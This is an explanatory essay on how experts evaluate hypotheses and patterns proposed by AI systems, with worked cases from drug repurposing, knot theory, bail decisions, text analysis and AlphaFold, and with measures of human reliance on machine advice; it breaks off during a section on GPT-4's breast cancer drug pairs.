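# How machine-discovered patterns and hypotheses affect expert judgement in science and decision-making

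## What machines propose and what experts do with it

Computer systems now produce patterns, groupings, causal diagrams, equations, hypotheses and proofs that no person specified in advance, which can together be called "machine-proposed structure". Expert judgement is a trained person's decision about what to believe, test or do when no rule settles it. Biologists, mathematicians, doctors and judges use this judgement when they decide what to make of machine-proposed structure. Philosophers of science, psychologists who study advice and researchers in human-computer interaction have all studied how experts do this, mostly with different vocabularies.

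Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, faced such a decision when he looked for drug targets for liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows chronic liver injury, among the proteins that control how cells package and read their DNA. Google's AI co-scientist, a set of cooperating AI agents running on the since-replaced Gemini 2.0 model, suggested three: histone deacetylases, DNMT1 and BRD4. Peltz picked two more from the literature, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of drugs against all five in organoids, tiny lab-grown samples of human liver tissue. The drugs against Peltz's two targets did not reduce the scarring. Drugs against two of the AI's targets, histone deacetylases and BRD4, blocked it, but the DNMT1 drug failed and poisoned the cells.

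Five targets in cultured tissue are a very small sample for comparing the machine's suggestions with Peltz's. If the two successes had fallen at random among the five, both would have been the machine's three times in ten. It is also a little unclear who chose the machine's three. Google DeepMind (2026) describes Peltz asking the system for three candidates with its reasoning, while *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* mentions that experts selected three top-ranked hypotheses from its output. The procedure is the useful part, because Peltz gave the machine's suggestions and his own the same test, and any of the five could have failed it.

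### Kinds of output, and what would show each one wrong

A proposal is testable when it is stated precisely enough that an experiment, a calculation or a proof check could show it to be wrong. Machine outputs differ considerably in how close they come to this standard.

| Output | The claim it amounts to | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for one case | This patient will relapse within a year | The year passes without a relapse |
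| Grouping | These cases belong together and differ from the rest | New data give different groups, or the groups differ in nothing except the features that formed them |
| Causal diagram | Changing one variable changes those its arrows lead to | An intervention on the first variable leaves the others unmoved |
| Equation or conjecture | A formula holds across a stated range, or every object of some kind has a property | A sound measurement off the curve, or a single counterexample |
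| Hypothesis in words | Some mechanism produces some effect | A consequence that follows strictly from the hypothesis fails to appear |
| Candidate molecule or material | This substance can exist and will do this job | Chemists cannot make it, or it does nothing in the assay |
| Proof | Each step follows from the ones before | A step that does not follow, or a formal statement that differs from the intended theorem |

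Some rows are simplified. For example, one patient cannot refute a prediction of a 70% chance of relapse. Checking it requires many patients with the same forecast, about 70% of whom should relapse if the forecast is accurate.

Groupings are also hard to evaluate because a clustering program told to find eight clusters will find eight in almost any data. Guan and colleagues used such a program to sort images of 16,333 organoids into eight clusters. The program used only image features, yet organoids that had received different drugs fell into the clusters in different proportions, which is some evidence that the clusters are meaningful. Causal diagrams are hard to evaluate because several can fit the same observations. A chain from A through B to C predicts the same pattern of correlations as the reverse chain, so choosing between them requires an intervention or outside knowledge, such as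 the order of events.

Hypotheses stated in words vary most in how testable they are. One hypothesis from the co-scientist was that changes in DNA methylation around certain genes "could be crucial", which is too vague for an experiment to refute. It became testable once it was tied to a named drug and a measured amount of collagen. Even then, the failure of one DNMT1 inhibitor is much stronger evidence against that drug at that dose than against the general idea.

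Sometimes a machine finds something before anyone has proposed what it means. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) describes how around 950 AI agents searched a huge DNA database and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. The company's experts do not know what the system does. Biologists can check that it exists, but they have no further claim to refute until someone proposes a function.

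Proposals vary as much in how hard they are to check as in their precision. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where verifying a candidate takes almost no resources, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A mathematician with a proof checker loses little by testing a bad proposal, but a biologist with one free bench and a year of funding has to judge proposals before testing them.

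### Early systems

Machines have proposed hypotheses since the 1960s. DENDRAL, a Stanford program, took a mass spectrum (a record of the fragments into which a molecule breaks) and looked for the structure that most plausibly explained it, as Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969) describe in *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*. The programmers distilled its rules from long interviews with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and other experts, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Computers, Artificial Intelligence, and Expert Systems in Biomedical Research*. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's disease, a circulation disorder, by a pattern of inference that later programs automated. *EpiphaNet* explains that one literature reported thicker blood in Raynaud's patients and a separate literature reported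 that dietary fish oil thins blood, but nobody had put the two together. Swanson did this by hand from article titles, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*. His judgement about which links were promising played a large part. When *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked everything connected to Raynaud's by the number of shared intermediate terms, fish oil came 1,025th.

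The robot scientist Adam, which British researchers put into service at the end of 2005, both proposed hypotheses and tested them. It proposed which yeast genes encode enzymes whose genes nobody had identified, then grew yeast strains lacking those genes. Each hypothesis was unambiguous, linking a specific gene to a specific enzyme. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, report 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and say that Adam's experiments confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. The researchers verified three of the conclusions by hand and found support for six more in the literature. Adam also wrongly concluded from growth tests that one gene encoded a glutaminase. The gene helps regulate metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern, but Adam's model of yeast did not include such regulation, so even a precise hypothesis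 passed its test without being checked against this alternative.

### Where an idea comes from and what supports it

Philosophers usually assign Swanson's hunch to the "context of discovery" and the evidence about fish oil to the "context of justification". Hans Reichenbach introduced these terms in 1938, and Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, explains that he meant to distinguish the actual development of theories from their rational reconstruction. In common use, the terms distinguish how someone came to have an idea from what supports it. Karl Popper separated the two sharply, holding that how an idea occurs to a person is a question for psychology and that the logic of science concerns only the tests the idea must then face.

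On Popper's view, the fact that a machine proposed a hypothesis counts neither for nor against it. This is a good first rule, but it needs two qualifications when the source is a program. First, how the program found the hypothesis affects how strongly the data support it. If the program searched a million patterns and reported the best one, a close fit to the data it searched is weak evidence, because some pattern was bound to fit. Second, a program's long record of correct predictions gives some reason to believe its next one, even before anyone checks it. That reason is strongest when the program is repeating one kind of prediction, and very weak when the hypothesis is unlike any before it.

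Critics also say the distinction leaves out a stage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* notes that philosophers have long disputed where to draw the line, and that some divide inquiry into generation, pursuit and assessment. Pursuit means developing an idea and deciding that it deserves effort. Experts do much of their work with machine proposals at this stage. Peltz, for example, did not have to believe the proposal about histone deacetylases was right before using organoids to test it.

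### Informed, deferring, displaced

A machine's proposal informs an expert's judgement when it changes the expert's own reasoning. Others can tell this has happened if the expert can give reasons for the new view and name evidence that would overturn it. An expert can learn from a proposal without accepting it, as when a chemist rejects a suggested compound but gains a better idea of which side reactions to worry about.

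Deference means adopting a machine's answer because the machine gave it, without assessing the matter independently. When the machine is right, an expert who defers looks the same as one who has worked through the problem and agrees, so experimenters plant errors to see whether the expert follows them. Deference is often sensible, as it is when using a calculator, but an expert who defers no longer serves as a check on the machine.

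In displacement, the expert stops doing the reasoning at all, and the skill, or the occasion for using it, disappears. Researchers can test for this by taking the machine away and seeing whether the expert can still do the task. Failure is evidence of displacement only if there is a record that the expert could do the task before.

The sign for "informed" is the easiest of these to fake, since a person can repeat a rationale that the machine supplied. Naming what would overturn the claim is the better half of the test because it is harder to copy from the machine.

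### Weight on advice

When the judgement is a number, psychologists measure the machine's influence directly. The person makes a first estimate, sees the machine's, and gives a final one:

weight on advice = (final − first) / (machine − first)

Suppose an expert first says 30, the machine's figure is 50, and the expert settles on 45. The expert moved 15 of the 20 points toward the machine's figure, so the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of zero means the expert ignored the machine, and a weight of one means the expert adopted its figure.

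People usually move less than that. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets and found average shifts of 32%, 37% and 48% towards advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) puts the weight at 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. Averages like these can hide what individuals do. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, point out that someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it whole the other 30% has a mean weight of 0.3 without ever having compromised. (In their own experiment, with 89 people judging proportions of coloured dots, averaging was in fact the commonest strategy.)

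Whether a high weight improves a judgement depends on the true value. For the expert who moved from 30 to 45, the error shrinks from 18 to 3 if the true value is 48, but grows from 2 to 17 if it is 28. The weight is 0.75 in both cases, and would be the same if the expert had merely anchored on the last number they saw.

The measure also has two narrower problems. When the machine's figure is close to the first estimate, the denominator is close to zero and a trivial revision gives an extreme weight, so *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* excludes cases where the two differ by less than five units. The more serious problem for science is that the formula needs a first estimate, and an expert who meets a hypothesis no one had thought of doesn't have one.

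### Appropriate reliance

An expert's reliance on a machine is appropriate when the expert accepts its correct outputs and rejects its incorrect ones.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert accepts | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Expert rejects | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

When automation bias leads someone to make an error because a machine suggested it, the case belongs in the top right-hand cell, which often holds many cases. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants corrected wrong AI advice in 40.0% of the trials where it came without an explanation and 37.7% of those where it came with one.

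*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives much the same definition as the common one but says that the literature has not defined the term well. The table omits the expert's initial answer, and experts who accept a correct answer they had already reached haven't shown that they can tell good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments and favour including the initial answer, which turns four cells into eight. The informative cases are those where the initial answer differs from the machine's, and two measures, with formulas in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), use only such cases. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched when they began wrong and the machine was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their answer when they began right and the machine was wrong.

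In an invented set of 100 yes-or-no cases, the expert and the machine both start out right in 70. In another 20, only the machine is right, and the expert switches to its answer in 15. In the remaining 10, only the expert is right, but keeps that answer in just 4, a relative self-reliance of 0.4. The expert ends up agreeing with the machine in 91% of cases and is right in 89%, up from 80% unaided. Accuracy improves even though the expert gives way in most of the cases where they could have caught the machine's error. The machine would have scored 90% by itself.

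Most of the measurements so far concern people with no special training. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used novices. All of these measures also need a known correct answer, which a new hypothesis doesn't have when the expert must decide about it. The answer may come years later, and judging the expert's decision by it can be unfair. An expert who rejected a proposal for excellent reasons is placed in the under-reliance cell if the proposal turns out to be correct. Sending a proposal for laboratory testing, as Peltz did, fits none of the four cells, because he had neither accepted nor rejected it.

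## Turning a model's pattern into a claim a person can state

Peltz could test the co-scientist's suggestions because they were the names of proteins. Many models produce only predictions. If a neural network predicts one property of an object from its others far more accurately than chance, the properties are almost certainly related. But nobody can prove, refute or reuse the relationship while it exists only as fitted numbers, so someone has to work out what it is and state it.

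### Knots

Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, describe how researchers at DeepMind and mathematicians at Oxford and Sydney went about this. A mathematician guesses that two descriptions of the same objects are related. The team generates many examples and trains a network to predict one description from the other. If the network beats chance on fresh examples, the team applies an attribution method, which estimates how strongly the predictions depend on each input. The mathematician uses the result to guess a formula, tests the formula, and goes round again if it fails. (A network that does no better than chance teaches them little, because the relationship may exist and be too complicated for that network.)

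As a toy example, suppose a network has to predict how many faces a flat-faced solid has from its number of vertices, number of edges, volume and surface area. Volume and area don't help, so attribution should single out vertices and edges, and a mathematician might then spot Euler's formula, faces = edges − vertices + 2. A cube has 12 edges and 8 vertices, so the formula gives 12 − 8 + 2 = 6 faces.

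The real problem was about mathematical knots, which are closed loops in space, like a tangled string with its ends glued together. Two loops count as the same knot if you can move one into the other without cutting it. Mathematicians tell knots apart with invariants, which are quantities that stay the same however you rearrange the loop.

One invariant, the signature, comes from algebra. A knot can form the edge of a surface, parts of which twist one way and parts the other. The signature is, roughly, the number of independent twists in one direction minus the number in the other. For a knot, it is always an even number.

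Hyperbolic volume and injectivity radius are geometric measurements of the space around a knot. For most knots, this space has a natural curved geometry called hyperbolic. Each such knot has only one hyperbolic geometry, as Adams explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Knot Theory*, so any measurement within it is an invariant. The hyperbolic volume is the total volume of the space. The injectivity radius describes how narrow the space gets. It is about half the length of the shortest loop that cannot shrink to a point, excluding the region right next to the knot, where loops can be arbitrarily short.

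Nobody knew of a link between the signature and this geometry, but the team guessed that there was one. They computed invariants for about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million random diagrams with 80 crossings, then trained a fairly small network to predict the signature from the geometry. The network was right for 78% of the knots held back for testing, against a baseline of 25%. Its errors were never larger than 2, which is the smallest possible error because every signature is even.

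For attribution, the team nudged each input, measured how much the network's error changed, and averaged the size of that change over all the knots. Three inputs stood out, all describing the shape of the cusp, which is the surface of a tube around the knot. A new network given only those three inputs was as accurate as the original.

Attribution gave the mathematicians only three numbers and a nonlinear relationship between them and the signature, and they looked for a single quantity that would capture it. Two loops lie on the surface of the tube. The meridian (μ) goes once round the tube, and the longitude (λ) goes once along the knot. Someone who sets off from the meridian at a right angle and walks straight ahead will travel along the knot and meet the meridian again, usually at a different point. The mathematicians defined the knot's "natural slope" as the sideways shift on this walk,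 measured in lengths of the meridian. If μ and λ are written as complex numbers, the slope is the real part of λ/μ. According to Adams, nobody had considered this invariant before. A straight-line model using the slope alone again reached 78%.

The slope tends to be about twice the signature, so a knot with slope 8 will usually have a signature near 4. The mathematicians conjectured that the gap between them can grow only in proportion to the volume. That is, there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that for every hyperbolic knot K

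|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

where σ is the signature. The conjecture fitted several large datasets drawn from different sources. It was false. The team set out to break it by closing up braids in which neighbouring strands wind round each other many times, and they generated about 36,000 knots of this kind. Among such braids they found counterexamples. Heavy twisting creates very short loops in the surrounding space, and the volume takes little notice of them. The injectivity radius does, and the theorem that the mathematicians went on to prove includes it:

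|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) inj(K)⁻³

Halving the injectivity radius makes this bound eight times looser. In practice the radius rarely gets very small, even for knots of large volume, so the bound is usually informative. The constant c has to be at least 0.23392 to fit the team's data, and they thought 0.3 might be enough. They also proved a version that replaces the injectivity radius with a correction for short loops. Both quantities ranked next after the cusp measurements in the attribution results, so the ranking that led the team to the slope also helped them with the repair.

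| Step | What the network and attribution contributed | What the mathematicians contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Suspecting a link | Nothing | Chose the signature and the geometric invariants |
| Checking that a link exists | Predictions that were 78% accurate | Chose the knots |
| Narrowing it down | A ranking of the inputs | Read the ranking and retrained on three inputs |
| Stating it | Nothing | Defined the slope and wrote the conjecture |
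| Refuting the conjecture | Nothing | Designed the braids |
| Correcting it | A ranking with injectivity radius and short loops near the top | Chose the new terms and proved the theorem |

The network mainly made the guess worth pursuing and showed the mathematicians where to look. Their judgement was well informed, because they knew what a counterexample to their claim would look like well enough to construct one. This division of labour is partly dated, since AI systems now write proofs themselves, including proofs of much harder results.

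Attribution can also reveal a pattern that involves information the network was never given. In the team's other project, a network took large unlabelled graphs as input and predicted certain polynomials attached to pairs of permutations. Attribution picked out the parts of each graph that mattered most to the prediction. When the mathematicians put the usual labels back on the edges, they found one type of edge in those parts more often than they expected. Someone who did not know the labels would have learned very little from the network's output. The unexpected pattern led the mathematicians to a way to split every such graph in two, and to a theorem for computing the polynomial from the two parts.

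Adams warns that many conjectures about knots have been true of simple knots and false of complicated ones. Testing a model on held-out knots doesn't guard against this, because those knots come from the same source as the training knots. He describes a network that predicted one invariant from another with 99% accuracy. The obvious explanation was the Knight Move Conjecture, which held for every knot in the dataset, but two mathematicians had already disproved it in 2018 with a knot of 38 crossings.

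### Mugshots

Attribution was useful for knots because every input already meant something to a mathematician, whereas a single pixel in a photograph means nothing by itself. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) faced this problem in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, which studies how judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, decide whom to jail before trial. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be rearrested. The judges detained about 23% of defendants.

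The two economists used 22,696 cases to train one model on the case records (charge, prior record, age and sex) and another on the mugshot alone, then tested both on 9,604 other cases. One measure of accuracy is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen detained defendant a higher score than a randomly chosen released one, where 0.5 is guessing. On this measure, a model combining both sources reached 0.780 and the mugshot model reached 0.625, so the mugshot alone gave 45% of the combined model's improvement over guessing (0.125 of 0.280). The mugshot model explained 0.03 of the variance and the combined model 0.11, which puts the mugshot's share at 27%.

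These are shares of the little that the models could predict. The face accounts for only about 3% of all the variation in the judges' decisions. Even so, judges jailed the quarter of defendants whose faces the model rated riskiest 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter it rated least risky. By comparison, the gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was 4.8 points.

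Ludwig and Mullainathan tested whether the model was just picking up race, age or attractiveness. They paid people to rate the mugshots for skin tone, attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness, and paid others to guess which of two defendants a judge had jailed. The guessers were right 51.4% of the time. Together, the ratings, guesses and demographics explained 22% of the variation in the model's predictions. Controlling for all of these left the predictions almost as strongly related to the judges' decisions.

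A saliency map, the image version of the attribution used on knots, didn't help. When the economists tried one on a model that predicts age, it highlighted nearly the whole face. A saliency map also shows only which parts of a picture matter, not how they matter. If it shows that whiskers distinguish cats from dogs, people still need to know whether longer whiskers make an animal more catlike.

So the economists generated pairs of faces instead. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one program makes synthetic mugshots and another classifies mugshots as real or synthetic, and trained it until the synthetic ones looked realistic. They then altered a synthetic face in small steps that raised the detention model's prediction while keeping the face realistic. In one pair, the predicted chance of detention was 13% for one version and 41% for the other. This method removes most of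 the irrelevant differences that exist between two real defendants. As a check, the economists made pairs that differed in predicted age. People picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and most of them described the difference as age or hair colour.

They then showed 54 people pairs of faces and asked them to guess which face the model rated as more likely to be jailed, giving the answer after each guess. Accuracy rose from little better than chance to 67% after 30 pairs. When asked to describe the difference, nearly 40% mentioned something like grooming. To look for another feature, the economists retrained the detention model on pairs of cases matched for grooming and skin tone, made new faces, and showed them to 52 people. This time, about 22% of the comments described a fuller or heavier face.

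Until then, the names had only described synthetic pictures. For each feature, a separate group of 343 people rated real mugshots on a nine-point scale without seeing the model's predictions. The economists compared these ratings with the predictions and with the judges' actual decisions.

| | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
|---|---|---|
| Change in predicted detention rate per standard deviation | −1.74 points | −2.17 points |
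| Change in actual detention rate per standard deviation | −2.0 points | −2.8 points |
| Gap in actual detention between top and bottom quarters | 5.5 points | 7 points |

Researchers who try many models on the same test cases can fit those cases by accident. To guard against this, Ludwig and Mullainathan left another 19,009 cases untouched until the journal had accepted the article, then repeated the main analyses on them. They report qualitatively similar results.

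The evidence is stronger for heavy faces than for grooming. When the economists controlled for demographics, the psychological ratings, the guesses and the other feature, the estimated effect of a heavy face barely changed. The effect of grooming fell by about half and was significant only at the looser 10% level. The two features also leave most of the model's pattern unexplained. Adding them to everything already known raised the explained share of its predictions from 22% to 27%. Some of the remaining 73% is probably noise, but nobody knows how much.

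To find out whether people who work in the courts already knew this, Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide. They talked about criminal records and judges who misunderstand the law, but nobody mentioned any aspect of appearance except race. When they were shown real mugshots and asked what mattered, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. Over 360 forecasts, they predicted detention about as well as the model did. Their forecasts and the model's together explained almost exactly as much of the variation in detention as the sum of what each explained separately, so the practitioners seem to have used different information from the model. However, the sample is small and includes no judges, who may already know that they prefer well-groomed defendants.

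None of this shows that grooming or a heavy face causes a judge to release anyone. In a further experiment, online participants acted as judges for defendants whose criminal records and altered faces were assigned at random. They were more willing to jail the less groomed and the less heavy-faced defendants. The effects were about as large as those of changing a defendant's predicted rearrest risk by 4 and 6 percentile points. This is decent evidence that these features can affect people's decisions, though online participants are under none of a judge's pressures. Ludwig and Mullainathan leave a real test to a field experiment, which could, for instance, vary the size of the screen on which a remote defendant appears.

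### Features of text

Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, point out that many of these procedures have the same four stages: score each item, contrast high scorers with low scorers, name the difference, and check the name on fresh data. They add that researchers have seldom compared the ways to carry out each stage systematically. Ludwig and Mullainathan scored faces with a detention model and hired people to name the difference, but suggested that a language model might one day do this instead.

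Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, automated the naming for text, with a method they call HypotheSAEs. It starts from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, 1,536 of them in this case, and texts with similar content get similar lists. A single number in the list usually mixes several topics and has no clear meaning. The method then has three steps:

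1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings. This is a network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a small number of active features. Because only a few features can be active for any text, each tends to correspond to one recognisable idea. The outcome of interest plays no part in this step.
2. Find the features that predict the outcome, such as clicks on a headline. The method uses lasso, a form of regression that penalises large weights and so sets most of them to zero.
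3. Show a language model some texts in which a chosen feature is active and some in which it is not, and ask what distinguishes them. The answer, for example "mentions being surprised or shocked", is the hypothesis.

Movva and colleagues also worked out how much predictive power the naming can lose. Let S be the difference in average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts that have a property and texts that lack it. They proved that

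S(name) ≥ S(feature) − δ

where δ = (1 − the smaller of precision and recall) / (the smaller of the share of texts where the feature is inactive and the share that the name does not fit). Precision here is how often the feature is active when the name fits, and recall is how often the name fits when the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active in 5% of texts and shifts the outcome by 0.30. If its name has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.85, δ is 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16, and the name must shift the outcome by at least 0.14. With a precision of 0.60 and the same recall, the name fits about 7% of texts, so δ is 0.40/0.93, or about 0.43, and the guarantee disappears. A loose name may still predict something, but the feature's success is then no reason to expect it.

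They used the method to find what in headlines predicts engagement, what in congressional speeches predicts the speaker's party, and what in restaurant reviews predicts the rating. Of its 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. Many are unsurprising, such as that Republicans talk about illegal immigration and that people who dislike a restaurant mention food safety. But for the headlines and speeches, the method also produced hypotheses that earlier detailed analyses had missed. The 15 hypotheses that failed each came from a feature that lasso had selected as predictive, so either the feature's link with the outcome did not hold up or its name did not describe the feature well.

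Other researchers have since applied the idea to new material. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses such features to describe how language models differ. It reports that requests for more context are much more common in Grok-4's responses than in GPT-5's, a difference of 45.6 points. It also names features for corrupted characters and for the marks that set off computer code, which are real patterns but of little interest to most people. Dell and Rambachan describe a project on child protection in Michigan, where 36% of investigators outperform a model trained on the structured case data. The researchers hope to learn from the investigators' written notes what the best ones notice.

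When a program generates hundreds of hypotheses, some are likely to pass a significance test by chance. Testing 1,000 features at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 50 significant results even if none of the features were related to the outcome. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore argues for pairing large-scale hypothesis generation with testing on the same scale.

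A pattern can mislead even when it isn't a fluke. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) give the example that mentions of national parks help predict a politician's party because public land is unevenly spread across the states, although parks are not inherently a partisan issue. Their successor to HypotheSAEs lets researchers specify the groups within which a difference has to hold, such as policy areas or time periods. One version subtracts each group's average from the features and the outcome, then gives small groups as much weight as large ones. The other adds combinations of feature and group, so it can find differences that point in opposite directions in different groups and cancel out overall.

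To test these, Xu and colleagues planted known differences in collections of congressional bills. Where the relevant topics were rarest, the averaging version scored 0.53 out of a perfect 1 at recovering them, and ordinary lasso scored 0.23. The version with combinations scored 0.21 there, but it was the only one that worked when a difference reversed direction. So users have to know which groups matter and which problem to expect before choosing a version. On real speeches and maths lessons, experts rated the hypotheses from the new methods as more useful than those that only the ordinary method produced.

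A series of disappointing results has led some researchers to doubt that sparse autoencoders are useful at all. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) reply in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that those results mostly concern acting on known concepts, and that the method is much better at finding unknown ones. The 45 significant hypotheses support this if "unknown" means that nobody had thought to look for the pattern, since a language model can only describe the pattern in existing words.

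### The objection about naming

A sceptic can accept all these numbers and still say that the machine discovered very little, because it only produced pairs of faces and people supplied the interpretation. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this the Rorschach test problem, after the ink blots in which people see whatever is already on their minds. For this reason, they asked outsiders to name the features rather than doing it themselves. Many of the outsiders independently gave the same answer, including people who had seen mostly different pairs.

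People who share a culture may read the same meaning into a picture, so their agreement on a name for a pattern isn't enough to show that the name is right. It is better to test the name, which is possible whatever its origin. Once someone has written down "well-groomed", other people can rate new faces for it, and researchers can check whether the ratings predict what judges do. Ludwig and Mullainathan found correlations that there would be no reason to expect if people had only projected the idea onto the faces.

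This reply successfully defends the claim about judges, but it does much less to show that the name describes what the model picked up. Ratings of how heavy a face looked still helped predict the judges' decisions after the economists controlled for the model's own prediction, so the idea of a heavy face includes something the model missed. It seems best to regard the idea as a human hypothesis that the model prompted. The natural slope is similar, since no part of the network was designed to compute it, but this doesn't trouble mathematicians because they have a proof.

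A test on held-out data also can't show which name for a pattern is right when the traits they describe are correlated. Well-groomed defendants may differ from others in income, health or how long they had been awake when the police took the photograph, and any new sample from the same jail will contain the same differences. Ludwig and Mullainathan checked for visible signs of drug use, mental illness and poverty, and the correlations held, but they could only check the alternatives they had thought of. "Well-groomed" is also a fairly vague name. When two people rated the same face for grooming, their ratings had a correlation of just 0.14. The economists averaged about eleven ratings per face in the test cases, which gives a steadier measure but doesn't show what the raters meant by "well-groomed".

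The most serious limit of testing on held-out data is that they usually come from the same source as the original data. The conjecture based on volume fitted millions of knots, but someone disproved it with braids built for that purpose. The equivalent test in the social sciences is an experiment, or at least data from another county with other judges. An expert who receives a named pattern should ask whether anyone has looked for the cases most likely to refute it.

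Relying on people to name a pattern also limits what a machine can contribute. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that their procedure could not have produced a wholly new concept such as gravity or probability, because participants could name only things they already understood. But words may not always be necessary. Researchers have taught grandmasters concepts from the chess program AlphaZero by showing them example positions.

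## Testing machine proposals in the laboratory

A precise claim can be tested, but someone still has to decide which claims are worth testing, what to measure, what to compare the result with and how to interpret the data. In recent laboratory work, machines have made some of these decisions. A positive result is weaker evidence for a hypothesis when the same system supplied both the hypothesis and the standard for judging it.

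### Protein structures as hypotheses

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its predictions cover about 200 million sequences, and each prediction gives every atom a position in space. AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score out of 100, and scores above 90 count as very high.

Crystallographers can check these predicted positions. They fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and use the scattered rays to calculate an electron density map, which shows where the electrons are. If a prediction puts atoms where the map is empty, it is wrong, at least for the protein in that crystal. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions with 102 such maps. Researchers usually compare predictions with the structures in the Protein Data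 Bank, a public archive, but those structures are people's interpretations of maps, so a disagreement could mean that the archived structure is wrong rather than the prediction. To avoid this, Terwilliger and colleagues calculated their maps without using the archived structures.

The archived structures fitted the maps much better than the predictions did, with an average correlation of 0.86 against 0.56. Warping each prediction to undo large-scale bending and shifts between parts of the protein closed more than a third of the gap. The table gives the errors for one carbon atom in the backbone of each amino acid. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart.

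| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error | Share of positions off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| For comparison: the same protein in two different crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The confidence score is informative, since errors grow steadily as it falls. But one in ten of the positions with very high confidence is too inaccurate for many purposes. The last row matters for interpreting that figure, because proteins flex and two experiments on the same protein also disagree somewhat.

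Side chains, the parts of amino acids that stick out from the backbone and often bind drugs, had similar problems. The maps clearly ruled out 7% of the predicted side-chain positions. The rate was the same among the 733 amino acids that biologists had singled out for discussion in their publications. An expert could not have found these errors by looking for odd chemistry, because only 0.2% of the predicted side chains had unusual shapes, compared with 1.5% in the archived structures.

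How much an error of 1.1 Å matters depends on what a biologist wants to do. It may make little difference to someone comparing distantly related proteins, which often differ by 2 or 3 Å, but it could ruin an attempt to work out how a drug fits into a protein's pocket. An expert can therefore reasonably accept a prediction for one purpose and demand an experiment for another.

AlphaFold also makes that experiment easier. X-ray detectors record how bright the scattered rays are but not their phases, which crystallographers need to calculate a map. They can estimate the phases from a model that resembles the protein, and *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases where AlphaFold's predictions worked after every model from the archive had failed. The data can still contradict a prediction that was used to calculate the map. Terwilliger and colleagues used AlphaFold predictions to calculate their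 own maps. In one map, the density averaged 2.8 where the archived structure has a particular side chain but was only 0.1 where AlphaFold had put it, on a scale where the whole map averages zero.

These error rates come from a fairly small set of structures that the team chose because they were relatively hard to solve. They apply to AlphaFold 2, which did not model drugs, ions and other molecules bound to the protein. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, includes many of these molecules, which addresses part of the criticism. But its prediction of how a drug binds is still a hypothesis that a crystallographer can check in the same way.

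### Drug pairs for breast cancer

Most biological hypotheses face a much cruder test than a density map, which checks a prediction at thousands of points. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, for pairs of existing drugs that would together harm a line of breast cancer cells while sparing non-cancerous breast cells. GPT-4 gave them 12 pairs, each with a one-sentence mechanism. The researchers found none of the pairs in the cancer literature and tested all 12.

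They scored each pair by how much more it inhibited the cells than the better of its two drugs did alone, averaged over a range of doses:

synergy = effect of the pair − effect of the more effective drug alone

If one drug stops 30% of growth, the other stops 20% and the two together stop 34%, the score at that dose is 4. Five of the 12 pairs had positive average scores, and three scored higher than both positive controls, which were pairs of drugs already used against breast cancer.

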